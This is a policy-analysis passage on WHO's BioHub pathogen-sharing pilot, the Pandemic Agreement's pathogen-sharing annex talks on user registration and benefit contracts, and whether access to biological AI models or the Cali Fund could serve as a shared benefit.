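The system's best-known shipment began on 29 November 2021, when South Africa told WHO that it wanted to deposit a sample of Omicron, then a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. To do so, it had to sign a Standard Material Transfer Agreement (SMTA). WHO reused the names of the influenza contracts for the BioHub's agreements, but the contents differ. The BioHub's SMTA1 covers a country's deposit, and its SMTA2 covers a laboratory's request and allows only non-commercial use.

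According to Health Policy Watch, South Africa and WHO signed on 4 December, and the sample left on 8 December and reached Spiez one working day later. A country that has already signed SMTA1 can skip most of the first step. It fills in a short form for each new sample, describing the material and stating what others may do with it.

WHO's (2024) report on the BioHub's pilot phase describes what Spiez does with a delivery. Staff sequence the original material, grow the virus in cultured cells and sequence the grown virus, which would show whether it had mutated in the process. They measure how much infectious virus they have, check for contamination and freeze small portions. If the supplying country agrees, Spiez uploads the sequence to a public database. The virus then appears in a public catalogue.

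A laboratory that wants the virus signs SMTA2, fills in a form for that sample and completes a biosafety and biosecurity checklist. WHO uses the checklist to judge whether the laboratory can handle the virus safely. If it can, Spiez sends a frozen portion. The BioHub's guiding principles also address one of Indonesia's old grievances, since recipients are supposed to credit the laboratory that supplied the virus and, "to the extent possible", involve its scientists in the research.

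WHO says that the country that received the first Omicron shipment from Spiez finished its preparations before it detected any cases at home. The system is meant to allow this kind of early preparation, but the evidence is WHO's own account of one unnamed country.

### Nine days or five weeks?

Health Policy Watch reported that Spiez had supplied laboratories around the world in under nine days. The exact figure, 8.75 days, is for the South African deposit, which was sent to Spiez, not from it. The dates span about ten calendar days, so WHO may have counted working days. The deposit was a single shipment of a virus that every health ministry was worried about.

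The average delivery took much longer, about 35 days from when a country expressed interest. The sample was in transit for only three of those days, and nearly all the rest went on contracts, permits and finding a courier. After a deposit arrived, Spiez needed roughly two weeks to finish the sequence analysis.

A virus that one country deposits and another requests has to make two such journeys. If each took the average time and nobody had signed anything in advance, the virus would take about 12 weeks to reach the second country, or less if the recipient did its paperwork while Spiez was still growing the virus. Signing early, as WHO advises, would therefore save more time than faster transport. WHO also found that import and export documents kept changing and that laboratories needed its help to keep up.

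### The missing contract for companies

BioPharma-Reporter's *New Switzerland based hub for pathogen storage, sharing and analysis* (2021) described a WHO plan to open the BioHub to manufacturers, who would develop medical products "for fair allocation to countries". The plan would have needed a third contract, SMTA3, for commercial use.

WHO never wrote the SMTA3 during the pilot. It would have to state what a company owes in return for a virus, and governments had agreed on that only for influenza. They were negotiating the question in the talks that led to the Pandemic Agreement, and had asked WHO not to pre-empt those talks. WHO expected to wait until May 2024. The annex that would settle the matter now has a target date of May 2027, and the contract documents on WHO's BioHub page are still the non-commercial ones from the pilot.

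Without an SMTA3, a country that deposits a virus gets public health information, credit in publications and possibly help for its laboratories, but no claim on vaccines. One of the BioHub's stated objectives is fair access to products for all countries, but the contracts contain nothing to bring this about. Indonesia stopped sending influenza viruses over much the same terms. The BioHub has avoided a similar protest so far, perhaps because participation is voluntary and companies can't obtain viruses from it.

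The omission also makes the BioHub a less useful precedent for AI, because companies train many of the largest biological AI models and the BioHub has never dealt with commercial users.

### Who used it during the pilot

According to WHO, eight countries had signed SMTA1 and 15 countries or territories had signed SMTA2 by May 2023. Four had signed both, so 19 had signed at least one. Both the United States and Russia were among them, which may be a point in favour of hosting the laboratory in Switzerland, although Russia neither sent nor received a shipment.

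Couriers made 30 deliveries, ten to Spiez and 20 from Spiez to 14 recipient countries or territories. WHO says 44 samples were shared. The catalogue's numbering reached 44 in early 2023, so this figure probably counts samples deposited at Spiez, not portions sent out.

Shipping cost $101,000 in total, with single shipments ranging from about $2,300 for Luxembourg to $6,400 for El Salvador. The facility cost about CHF 650,000 a year, roughly half of it for staff. If spending ran at that rate for the two years of the pilot, the laboratory cost more than CHF 40,000 per shipment, over ten times as much as the courier. Most of the money paid for keeping the laboratory ready. It can't have covered building a maximum-containment laboratory, which Switzerland already had.

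WHO concludes that everyone who asked for samples for non-commercial use got rapid and equitable access, whatever their level of development. That may be true of those who asked, but ten of the 14 recipients were high-income economies, and the other four were Brazil, Ghana, India and South Africa. Only laboratories able to handle a dangerous virus can receive one, and many poorer countries have few such laboratories.

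Independent demand was also smaller than 20 outgoing shipments would suggest. Twelve of the 14 recipients got the same six variants, and two of those twelve also got a seventh. The six match those that Spiez produced for *A Global Collaborative Comparison of SARS-CoV-2 Antigenicity Across 15 Laboratories*, a study of whether different laboratories get comparable results when they test how well antibodies block a variant. The other two recipients, Luxembourg and Portugal, got the original Omicron strain. Most of the shipments therefore seem to have served one coordinated study. This was a good use of the BioHub, because the study needed identical material in every laboratory, which would have been hard to provide through one-to-one exchanges. But these shipments are weak evidence that researchers were turning to Spiez on their own initiative.

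### Compared with other collections

For comparison, FIND, a non-profit that works on diagnostic tests, set up a network of biobanks in 2020, during the same pandemic. *FIND integrated biobanks* reports that the network's six sites on four continents collected 100,000 samples, distributed 1,100 and supported ten projects to develop tests, three of them industrial. *From biorepositories to data repositories* reports that the Washington COVID-19 biorepository in the United States received 63 requests from 12 countries and approved 45. The biorepository rejected some applicants because it had run out of the sample or because they lacked a suitable laboratory. Some approved applicants could not meet its legal terms on global access or get the samples across a border.

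The BioHub compares poorly by volume. FIND reaches the same conclusion in its paper, noting that the BioHub had shipped only 44 strains and no human specimens. FIND also claims that only four countries had signed contracts, but this misreads WHO's figures, in which four is the number that had signed both types. FIND has its own model to promote, and the comparison is not exact, because FIND and Washington mainly supplied patients' samples to people developing tests, whereas Spiez grew live virus, which fewer laboratories need or can accept. In its pilot, the BioHub reached slightly more countries than the 12 that applied to Washington.

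The BioHub had little traffic even though some laboratories elsewhere needed more virus. *Preparing better*, a review of the American programme that tested COVID-19 treatments, reports that regulatory requirements delayed the sharing of live virus. Research groups had to grow their own, which substantially slowed preclinical testing. Even well-funded American scientists could have used a quick supplier, but the BioHub was too small to supply most of them.

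The system has grown since. By October 2025 it had engaged 76 laboratories from 30 countries, in all WHO regions, according to Mexico Business News' *WHO Adds MERS-CoV Isolate to BioHub to Boost Global Research* (2025), though "engaged" may include laboratories that never received anything. The collection then held 33 SARS-CoV-2 variants, three types of mpox virus, the Oropouche virus and a new isolate of the Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV).

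The MERS isolate shows the value of the BioHub better than the coronavirus variants do. MERS kills about 37% of people with confirmed infections and has no licensed vaccine, but outbreaks are sporadic and researchers have found the virus hard to obtain. Most worked with a branch of the virus that nobody had detected since 2015. The new isolate, from a camel, belongs to a branch now common in African herds. Without the BioHub, a researcher with no contacts in the right laboratory would have had little chance of getting it.

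Deposits remain a problem, and the BioHub has come to depend on its host country, Switzerland, for much of its new material as well as its building. Of the 14 catalogue entries numbered 2024 or 2025, nine carry a Swiss strain label, three are from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one is from Italy and one is from Hong Kong.

WHO wants a BioHub facility in each of its regions, but its reports still describe only the one in Spiez as operating. In February 2026, negotiators of the pathogen-sharing annex were discussing a wider WHO laboratory network. In *Existing Practices on the Sharing of Pathogen Information*, Patnaik (2026) looked to the BioHub for lessons.

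### Mpox arrives during the pilot

In 2022 mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread to many countries where it had rarely or never appeared, and WHO declared an international emergency. When laboratories asked to share the virus through the BioHub, WHO refused because it had told member states that the pilot would handle only SARS-CoV-2.

The limit on which pathogens the BioHub handled came from WHO's promise to governments that were negotiating the general rules for pathogen sharing and did not want a pilot to settle them in advance. The Spiez laboratory could handle more dangerous viruses than mpox, and the Swiss agreement covered SARS-CoV-2 "or other pathogens with epidemic or pandemic potential". WHO had planned to add other pathogens in 2022.

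WHO had a reason to keep that promise. The BioHub is voluntary, and a country that saw WHO stretch the terms once might hesitate to deposit anything later. But as a result, a system designed for emergencies played no part in the next one, the 2022 mpox outbreak. The catalogue shows how long the gap lasted. Its first mpox entries, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have reference numbers from 2023. Its only strain of clade IIb, the type of mpox virus involved in the outbreak, dates from 2022 but has a reference number from 2024.

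After the pilot, WHO proposed broadening the scope to include every pathogen on its list of research priorities and any other that causes an international emergency. The scope would then expand when an emergency begins, without a new decision for each virus.

An AI host would run into this problem more often. If its founding agreement named particular models, or models trained on particular viruses, the list would soon be out of date, and each addition could reopen the political argument. A rule based on hazard would last longer. The Biosecurity Data Levels are one attempt at such a rule for data, though someone would still have to decide how to classify each new model.

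### A locked section in a public database

The BioHub deals mainly in samples, but every deposit also produces a sequence. During the pilot, Spiez uploaded the sequences to public databases if the supplying country consented. WHO listed other options for the next phase. A country could let only WHO use the sequence, for public health analysis, or the sequence could go into a secure compartment of a public database. Users of that compartment would have to meet extra conditions, such as providing certain benefits or explaining why their research matters for public health. WHO also suggested an advisory group, which might advise on who should get access.

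This is the closest the BioHub has come to an enclave, and it was only an option to explore. Asking researchers to explain their purpose resembles the "safe projects" step in the Five Safes. But WHO did not describe any way for researchers to run code inside the compartment or any check on what they take out. An approved user could presumably download the sequence and keep it.

The country that supplied a sequence would also decide whether to restrict it, and WHO's examples of conditions concern a fair return more than misuse. A country could restrict a harmless sequence to keep its bargaining power, or publish a hazardous one to be helpful. Biosecurity requires basing the decision on what a model could learn from the data. The two systems could share the same restricted database, but they would have different criteria for what goes in it.

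### Borrowing a computing centre

The BioHub gives some idea of what would happen if a government offered WHO a secure computing centre for hazardous biological AI models on the terms that Switzerland offered its Spiez laboratory. WHO has announced no such plan.

A national centre hosting a biological AI model for WHO could start quickly. Spiez received South Africa's virus less than seven months after the memorandum, and nobody had to ratify anything first. The centre would already have guards, vetted staff and backup systems that its government pays for. WHO could approve the users while the host state held the model's weights. If the arrangement worked, a second country could adopt the same documents, since WHO wrote the BioHub's terms of reference and operating procedures with later facilities in mind.

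The Spiez laboratory already worked with dangerous viruses, so the BioHub's work was familiar to it. A host with comparable experience would be harder to find for biological AI. A government computing centre may be very good at keeping intruders out but have nobody who can tell whether a protein design is hazardous. The BioHub's method of approving users would also transfer poorly. WHO uses a checklist to establish whether a laboratory can contain a virus, but a scientist who logs in to an enclave has no virus to contain, so the host would have to judge her project and her results instead.

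Users would also depend more on the host state, because they would need its permission every day, not just until a parcel arrived. A court order, a sanctions decision or a new export rule could cut off everyone from a particular country mid-project. The host state might decide that a query from abroad counts as an export of the model's capabilities and requires a licence.

A Swiss member of parliament has already raised this concern from the user's side. In June 2026, E. Revaz asked the government what Switzerland should do about the deactivation of two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which American authorities had ordered. The Swiss Science Council's *Rétrospective par sujet* (2026), a list of parliamentary business, includes the question. Scientists who used an enclave in Switzerland would have the same worry about the Swiss government.

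The host's support could weaken too. When the BioHub began, Switzerland described its help as support for the "initial phase", in a statement quoted in Drug Target Review's *WHO and Switzerland launch BioHub for pathogen storage and analysis*. That phase has lasted more than five years, and the government is still friendly to WHO. Swissinfo's *Baume-Schneider applauds WHO for hantavirus management* quotes the Swiss interior minister calling WHO "irreplaceable" in May 2026. But the Swiss Science Council's list for June 2026 includes two questions from Wyssmann about Spiez, one on whether the laboratory is a global hub for biological weapons and the other on its potential for use as a weapon and Swiss neutrality. The titles show how hosting foreign viruses can become a domestic dispute, though they are not evidence of any wrongdoing at Spiez. A computing centre full of models that its own operators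 call too dangerous to publish would probably attract at least as much suspicion.

The founding agreement could reduce these risks by requiring long notice before the host state withdraws, limiting the grounds on which its authorities may suspend a user, and specifying who compensates whom after a leak. It could also provide for a second copy of the weights in another country, so that work could continue if the first host stopped providing access. But a thief could then steal the weights from either site, so the model would be only as safe as the less secure one.

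## The pathogen-sharing annex: who must sign a contract to get data

WHO never wrote a BioHub contract for companies because governments were already negotiating companies' obligations in the Pandemic Agreement talks. Those talks produced a treaty in May 2025 but left pathogen sharing to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), which would cover both samples and sequence information. Governments disagree most about who must sign a contract before getting them, and a host for biological AI models would face much the same question.

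### What Article 12 already fixes

Article 12 of the treaty commits governments to a system in which countries share pathogens and sequence information quickly, and benefits reach others quickly and fairly. Buder explains that the two commitments stand "on an equal footing", the phrase governments had used for influenza in 2011. The system must let people trace where samples and data came from, where they went and how they were used. It must also preserve open access to data and the speed that research needs, so each camp can find support for its position in the article.

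Article 12, as published by WHO (2025), also requires each participating manufacturer to give WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of its real-time production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A factory making 10 million vaccine doses a week would provide 2 million of them if it met the target, at least half of them free. Under the most common influenza contract, it would provide 1 million, 800,000 of them free. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), a periodical from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes a fixed share of production as one of developing countries' key requests.

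But a treaty binds governments, not companies. A company owes WHO doses only if it has signed a contract with WHO, and Article 12 leaves the annex to define who counts as a participating manufacturer. A company that can get the sequence without signing anything has little reason to volunteer a fifth of its output, which is why a dispute over who may log in to a database has held up the treaty.

In May 2026, the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year and extended their task to "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder notes that this leaves less room for voluntary benefits. The decision does not settle whether the annex will include complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to use in separate negotiations with each manufacturer.

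### Holding an unknown user to a promise

More than 80 developing countries want users to accept binding terms before they get anything. Most belong to the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, whose 33 members include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. They argue that WHO can enforce benefit-sharing only if it knows who the users are, which requires them to register and sign first. The European Union and several other developed states reply that such requirements would slow science or drive it elsewhere, and they want some databases to stay open to anonymous users.

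The most detailed accounts of the talks come from Third World Network (TWN), an advocacy group that sides with the developing countries and relies heavily on unnamed delegates. Its descriptions of the rival proposals largely match those of Buder, who writes for a German political foundation, but its judgements about who won an argument deserve more caution. Other outlets also use TWN's staff as sources, so reports that agree are not always independent.

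Developing countries insist on enforcement because of what happened during COVID-19. According to *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026), Caribbean states told the July session that pathogens and sequences had been shared on time, but small islands still got vaccines last because they had little purchasing power. They said voluntary measures would not help them. In November, Indonesia said on behalf of the Group for Equity that no country wanted its pandemic response "to depend on charity", according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). To enforce promises to share benefits, WHO has to know who made them, because it can't take an anonymous user to arbitration.

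Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), the non-profit that studied the influenza contracts, agrees that companies should be bound but doesn't think WHO needs to know who downloaded a sequence. A company can hide its use of a database but not its sale of a vaccine. Under KEI's proposal, as Cullinan describes it, governments would require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO on access to the product. The duty would apply however the company got the sequence. KEI expects that researchers will often be able to get pathogens or sequences outside WHO's system, which would give companies little reason to accept the system's terms.

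This would close the gap that synthetic genes have opened in the influenza contracts. But it depends on governments with large markets adopting the rule, and a country outside the treaty would not have to. The rule would also take effect late. During a pandemic, a regulator might have to choose between waiving the rule and keeping an effective vaccine off the market, and a country deciding today whether to share a virus may not want to rely on the regulator to enforce it. The rule would work less well for AI, because a developer can publish a biological AI model without a regulator's approval.

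### Signing before access or after

If WHO does need to know its users, it could identify them before they get the data or trace them afterwards. The Africa Group wants each user to register once with a central hub and accept the benefit-sharing terms at the same time. In December 2025 the Africa Group and the Group for Equity proposed three standard contracts and asked the other governments to start negotiating them. The EU objected that the drafts were out of date by July and that negotiating them would duplicate work on the annex.

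Several databases would rather trace users after sharing data than identify them beforehand. On 7 and 8 July 2026, negotiators met representatives of GenBank, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan, three linked public collections, and of two other databases, GISAID and Pathoplexus. *User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS says developing countries* (Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, 2026) reports that the three public collections did not want to police their users. All the databases except GISAID suggested using AI to search patent applications, regulatory filings and publications for the identifiers attached to shared sequences, though they conceded that this would be difficult. The search would also find a company only after the company had published or filed something, when it might already have a product and little reason to negotiate.

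The EU's hybrid model has green, orange and red access pathways, which differ in whether and when the user signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The table compares them with the Africa Group's federated model, based on Shashikant and Ramakrishnan's descriptions of both.

| Route | To get a sample | To get sequence information | Duty to share benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU green | Sign a shipping agreement | No contract with WHO | None |
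| EU orange | Sign a transfer agreement and promise to sign a WHO contract | Promise to sign a WHO contract | Begins when the user signs; no deadline |
| EU red | Sign a WHO contract first | Sign a WHO contract first | Begins before access |
| Africa Group | Accept a standard material transfer agreement before shipment | Register and accept the terms | Begins before access |

Under the EU's proposal, some databases would require registration, while others would let users click to accept the terms of use without giving a name. WHO's secretariat offered a third design, which it described as a blend of the members' ideas. This would also allow anonymous downloads, and WHO would trace some users afterwards. Delegates from both camps told TWN that the design misrepresented their proposals.

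The best defence of the EU's approach is that much early research never leads to a product. According to Buder, the EU and other industrialised countries argued that full contracts at that stage would burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system. The influenza contracts offer some support for this argument, because under them universities need only consider making a contribution. But those universities still sign, so WHO knows who they are.

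The orange pathway could be a compromise, but Shashikant and Ramakrishnan point out that it sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. They trace the idea to a 2014 EU regulation that lets users get emergency pathogens first and sign within a specified period. Adding a deadline and a penalty would answer much of the criticism without delaying the start of research. It would not help with anonymous users, because nobody could hold them to the deadline.

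### How much registration would slow research

The usual example in favour of open sharing is January 2020, when Chinese scientists uploaded the genome of the new coronavirus to a public database. David Reddy, who heads the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, says this "worked incredibly well" and was part of why vaccines came so quickly, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel on pandemic governance, says scientists used a range of databases in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. She thinks a hybrid model best fits that practice, but she also wants enforceable benefit-sharing and identifiers that trace how people use the data.

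The 2020 example shows the value of publishing a genome quickly, but it is weaker evidence for anonymous access, since registered users could have downloaded the same genome minutes later. According to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, Germany has argued at WHO that GISAID counts as open access even though users must register and accept a data agreement. Pathoplexus, which lets scientists choose between open release and temporary restrictions, reportedly told negotiators that registration did not necessarily conflict with its values. GISAID showed how it could issue an access token for the new system.

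According to TWN, the EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland still objected that registration and data agreements might not be technically feasible. One delegate told TWN that nothing impractical about them had emerged in the July sessions. Delegates who already wanted registration are not neutral judges of its practicality, but a login page seems at least as practical as searching the world's patent filings.

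Some of the requirements that developing countries want would burden researchers much more than others. A login takes little time. A benefit-sharing contract may need a lawyer, and paperwork caused most of the delay in the BioHub's deliveries. A standard contract accepted online would avoid much of that work. The Africa Group's limit on downloads would be a greater burden, because researchers often want to combine sequences from many countries on their own computers. To show that remote analysis can be quick, the Africa Group cites a European project that answers a query across 22 countries in about 5 to 30 minutes, but a large comparison could need many queries.

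Data available outside the system threaten the developing countries' plan more than slow logins do, because a company can take a sequence from any source that offers it without conditions. Speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region in November, Pakistan said that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share confidently "when they can see what comes back". Some companies could still avoid the obligation by using an outside source, though a careful one might well pay for legal certainty.

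Governments may also create alternative sources themselves. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* describes deals that the United States, which has left WHO, was negotiating with several African countries. The countries would have to share all their information on pathogens with epidemic potential in return for aid against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Several had little power to refuse. A country that accepted would have less to bargain with at WHO.

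This evidence supports registering users more strongly than it supports making all of them sign benefit-sharing contracts at the start. Registration is a small burden and gives WHO someone to contact. As long as companies can get the same sequences elsewhere, contracts will secure fewer doses than their supporters hope. KEI's rule for product sales is therefore a useful addition to registration, though it can't replace it.

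### What the November meeting left open

The two camps entered the autumn far apart. Just before the September session, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). When the session opened, nearly every regional bloc that spoke asked for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

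The working group's ninth session ran from 2 to 13 November and ended without a finished annex. But one of its co-chairs, Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil, reported significant progress on both access and benefits, according to an AFP story in Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators had moved forward on sharing benefits within a legally binding system and on dividing roles among the partners, and had examined what laboratories could do. Further sessions are due in January, February and March 2027.

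The positions from July and September show in more detail how much remains to be settled. Suppose a national laboratory finds an unfamiliar virus in a bat colony. Its government would first have to decide whether the virus is a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which the September draft defines as a pathogen that could spread from person to person in a sustained way and cause a pandemic emergency. Governments had begun to agree on combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. The bat virus would not be on the list, so its status would depend on the criteria, but negotiators had not yet discussed the passages on the list or the criteria.

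They also disagreed about whether the definition should "include" the pathogens identified in these two ways or be "comprised of" them. According to Ramakrishnan, most developed countries preferred "include", while many developing countries wanted "comprised of" so that everyone would know exactly what the system covers. The choice affects both access and benefits. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise products at that stage. A delegate from a developing country replied that, without early benefits, countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share.

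Countries disagreed about how soon a government should have to report a qualifying virus. Many, especially developed ones, wanted it to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying the virus. The EU worried that a country might keep a dangerous virus to itself because it posed no active risk. Others replied that a virus in a remote animal population might not threaten anyone yet, and that the government should assess the risk before reporting it. Governments broadly agreed on four elements: a risk assessment, a notice to WHO, sharing through designated bodies, and a persistent identifier on both the sample and its sequence. They had not agreed to make these steps legally required.

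In both models, the sample would then go to the WHO Coordinated Laboratory Network, a proposed group of national laboratories, reference laboratories and specialised international institutions. WHO would recognise the members and set their terms, and each transfer would need a binding agreement on the sample's use, safe handling and onward shipment. Some governments did not want laboratories in countries outside the treaty to join or receive samples, while the EU thought contracts with WHO would provide enough protection.

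The July draft did not specify what would make the laboratories' own duties binding. Some delegations feared that the laboratories would operate without comprehensive contracts, as existing WHO networks do. Indonesia's experience with WHO's unenforceable guidance on influenza viruses gives them good reason for that fear.

The virus's sequence would go to one or more databases that WHO recognises. Buder finds that both models would require these databases to meet common standards on provenance, transparency and onward sharing. It was still in dispute whether they may admit anonymous users or allow downloads of raw data. The whole system would also have an advisory group, but in September governments were still discussing who would sit on it and whom it would report to. An AI host would want to know these details early, because such a group could end up judging how hazardous a new pathogen's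 data are.

### Fair returns, safety and a single register

Developing countries want to register users so that they get a fair return on what they share, while biosecurity researchers want to do so to keep hazardous data and models from people who would misuse them. The governments' proposals concern the first aim, and the link to AI safety is an inference.

At WHO, the governments of poorer countries are asking for everybody to register, while several rich ones defend anonymous access. This runs against the worry that identity checks would shut out foreign scientists and those from poorer countries. But governments do not always speak for their scientists, and a virologist in a small laboratory in Africa might value an instant anonymous download as much as one in Europe does.

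Both aims could use much of the same equipment. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan report that the central hub in the federated model would operate as an enclave, with a secure virtual workbench for running complex models across many countries' databases. Biosecurity researchers want much of this for their most hazardous data, and would also screen users and check what leaves the enclave.

The two aims diverge once particular people apply. The following users are invented.

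| User | What a system for fair returns needs | What a safety system needs |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine company designing a product from a new sequence | The company's name, a contract and a record of what it sells | Proof of identity and normal security |
| A doctoral student who retrains a model on virus data and wants to publish the weights | Very little, since the student sells nothing | A check of the data's hazard level and possibly a ban on releasing the weights |
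| A developer that sells access to a biological AI model trained on shared sequences | A contract, if the annex treats the model as a product of the data | A review of the model, its users and its outputs |
| Someone who uses a false name to look for ways to make a virus more harmful | Very little, since this person will never sell a vaccine | Detection of the false identity before access |

The student and the impostor barely matter for collecting vaccine doses, but they are the users who most need checking for safety. A register built only for benefit-sharing might accept any name and email address, because a company that wants legal certainty has no reason to lie. For safety, someone would have to verify each user's identity, institution and purpose.

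In July, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, asked negotiators to clarify how the annex would treat derivatives, including synthetic products and compounds developed from shared sequences. A trained model might count as a derivative. If it did, its developer could owe benefits even without making a drug or vaccine. WHO would then have a reason to keep a record of who trains models on the data, which biosecurity researchers would also find useful.

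Leaks would do more damage to a safety system than to benefit-sharing. If the makers of 90% of pandemic vaccines signed contracts, WHO would receive a large supply even though the other makers contributed nothing. A safety system that keeps 90% of copies secure has failed if somebody publishes one of the remaining copies, because anyone can then copy it. Persistent identifiers help a country claim its share of a product years later, but they can't be used to recall a hazardous dataset.

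Under the federated model, the supplying country keeps control of its data. The written proposal rules out downloads altogether, but Shashikant and Ramakrishnan say the hub would allow downloads that the supplying country permitted. Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, calls the country's control the "design crux" of the system. As with the restricted compartment that WHO considered for BioHub sequences, the country's decision might not reflect how hazardous the data is, and a safety system would sometimes have to overrule it.

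Refusals could undermine the exchange. A benefit-sharing system has reason to admit anyone who accepts its terms, because every user might eventually contribute something, but a safety system has to turn some applicants away. If those included scientists from the country that supplied the virus, their government could fairly object that it had shared its data and lost access to the research. It might then stop sharing, which would hurt both systems.

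One login could still serve both purposes if different bodies made the decisions. WHO's register would confirm who a user is and record that she has accepted the benefit-sharing terms, which would be enough to get most sequences. A separate body would decide whether she could use the small set of hazardous data and models for her project, and neither the supplying country nor the body that collects benefits could overrule it. The operators would also have to limit who can read the logs, since a record of every query would show governments and competitors what she is working on.

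This arrangement depends on the annex requiring registration. If governments adopt the EU's model with its anonymous databases, AI developers could train on the sequences there without WHO knowing who they were. An AI host would then have to build and pay for its own register, and persuade scientists to join it without being able to offer them WHO's pathogen data in return.

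## Whether access to a biological AI model can count as a shared benefit

A host without WHO's pathogen data would still have its models, which might be valuable to the countries that supply data. A government that shares the first sequences of a new virus could receive access to an AI model trained on them, alongside vaccines and money. Whether this would be a fair return depends on the kind of access, because a developer or host could offer four different kinds.

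In the most limited form of access, the host runs the model for a scientist and sends back the result, for example to tell her which new variants of a virus her laboratory should watch most closely. The host could instead admit her to an enclave, where she could run her own code on the model and perhaps retrain it. It could also give her time on powerful computers to run or train her own models. Or the developer could hand over the model's weights.

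Once a model exists, it takes few extra resources to answer another user's queries or share the weights, which anyone can copy. Access through an enclave takes more, because somebody has to check each user's results. Computing time is limited, so an hour that one laboratory uses is unavailable to others.

### What WHO's negotiators would count

Benefits can be money, products such as vaccine doses, or help that makes the recipient more capable, such as training and technology transfer. Negotiators usually call the last kind non-monetary. In March 2026, the officials who steer the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG) proposed wording for the whole pathogen-sharing annex that includes all three kinds.

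Under the IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex* (2026), a manufacturer would supply products in a pandemic, pay a yearly sum and commit to at least two options from a list of capacity-building, research cooperation, quick access to products during smaller health threats, licences for manufacturers in developing countries, and other technology transfer. Other commercial users would pay and choose at least one option from nearly the same list. Non-commercial users would have to involve scientists from the laboratory that supplied the virus and consider further help, such as outbreak forecasting.

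The March draft does not mention AI. The Africa Group's July proposal refers to "model outputs", but as results that may leave a node, not as a benefit. A company that sells access to a biological AI model would probably be grouped with the other commercial users, because that is where the March draft puts developers that make no medical products. The company could describe free accounts as capacity-building, or a project in an enclave as research cooperation. Sharing the model's weights would fit best under technology transfer, but the draft allows this only "as mutually agreed", so no country could insist on getting them.

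These readings are plausible but may not last, because negotiators were still discussing the definition of benefits in July, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

Two of the draft's rules would also work differently for AI than for vaccines. Users may not claim intellectual property over sequences in the form they receive them, but a model's weights are not in that form, so a developer could apparently claim rights over the model. Users must also use the sequences only to prevent, prepare for or respond to pandemics. A vaccine against the virus meets this condition, but a developer could sell a general model trained partly on the same sequences to cancer researchers. The draft leaves uses beyond its scope to other laws on access and benefit-sharing, and it would be hard to say which law covers which part of a model's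 weights.

### AI companies and the Cali Fund

The UN's Convention on Biological Diversity is more explicit about AI. In November 2024, its member governments adopted a decision in Cali, Colombia, on sequence information from living things generally. *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) asks companies that profit from this information to pay into a new Cali Fund, mainly for conservation. Its list of sectors that may benefit includes services related to sequence information, "including artificial intelligence".

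A company that uses sequence information should pay if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. An AI company with $100 million in assets and $200 million in revenue would exceed the first two thresholds even if it made a loss. It would owe $200,000 based on revenue but nothing based on profit, and the decision does not specify who chooses between the two rates. Many AI companies could have reason to prefer the rate based on profit.

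The Fund was supposed to raise about $1 billion a year, but payment is voluntary and almost nobody has paid. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records a single deposit by the end of 2025, $1,000 from a company called TierraViva AI. After $7 in interest and a $10 fee, the Fund held $997 and had given out nothing. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) puts the total at $10,588 by 10 November 2026, from five small companies.

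Most influenza companies eventually pay WHO, but they need a network that supplies new viruses, and WHO can identify them. A company can download sequences from public databases without paying the Cali Fund. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* quotes Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, as saying that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Companies also worry about paying twice if national authorities do not accept the Fund's certificates.

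Astrid Schomaker, who heads the convention's secretariat, called the sums disappointing but unsurprising for a new instrument, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. New funds do take time, but governments have given companies little new reason to pay. Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that at their October 2026 meeting in Armenia, governments confirmed the rates only as a recommendation and left other rules for 2028.

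The decision's non-monetary provisions may be more relevant to model access. All users are supposed to share non-monetary benefits, including universities, which are not expected to pay. The help should meet needs that the recipients identify, so a developer could not fulfill its duty by offering accounts that nobody had asked for. Governments may also set aside part of the Fund so that developing countries have "access to the tools and expertise" they need to benefit from sequence information. A biological AI model could be one of those tools, but the Fund would have to pay for it and has almost no money.

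The decision also places duties on organisations that run "databases tools and models", such as telling users that they may have to share benefits. "Models" probably does not mean AI models here. An earlier paragraph uses the phrase "tools and models, such as databases", which suggests that the word means ways of organising access to data.

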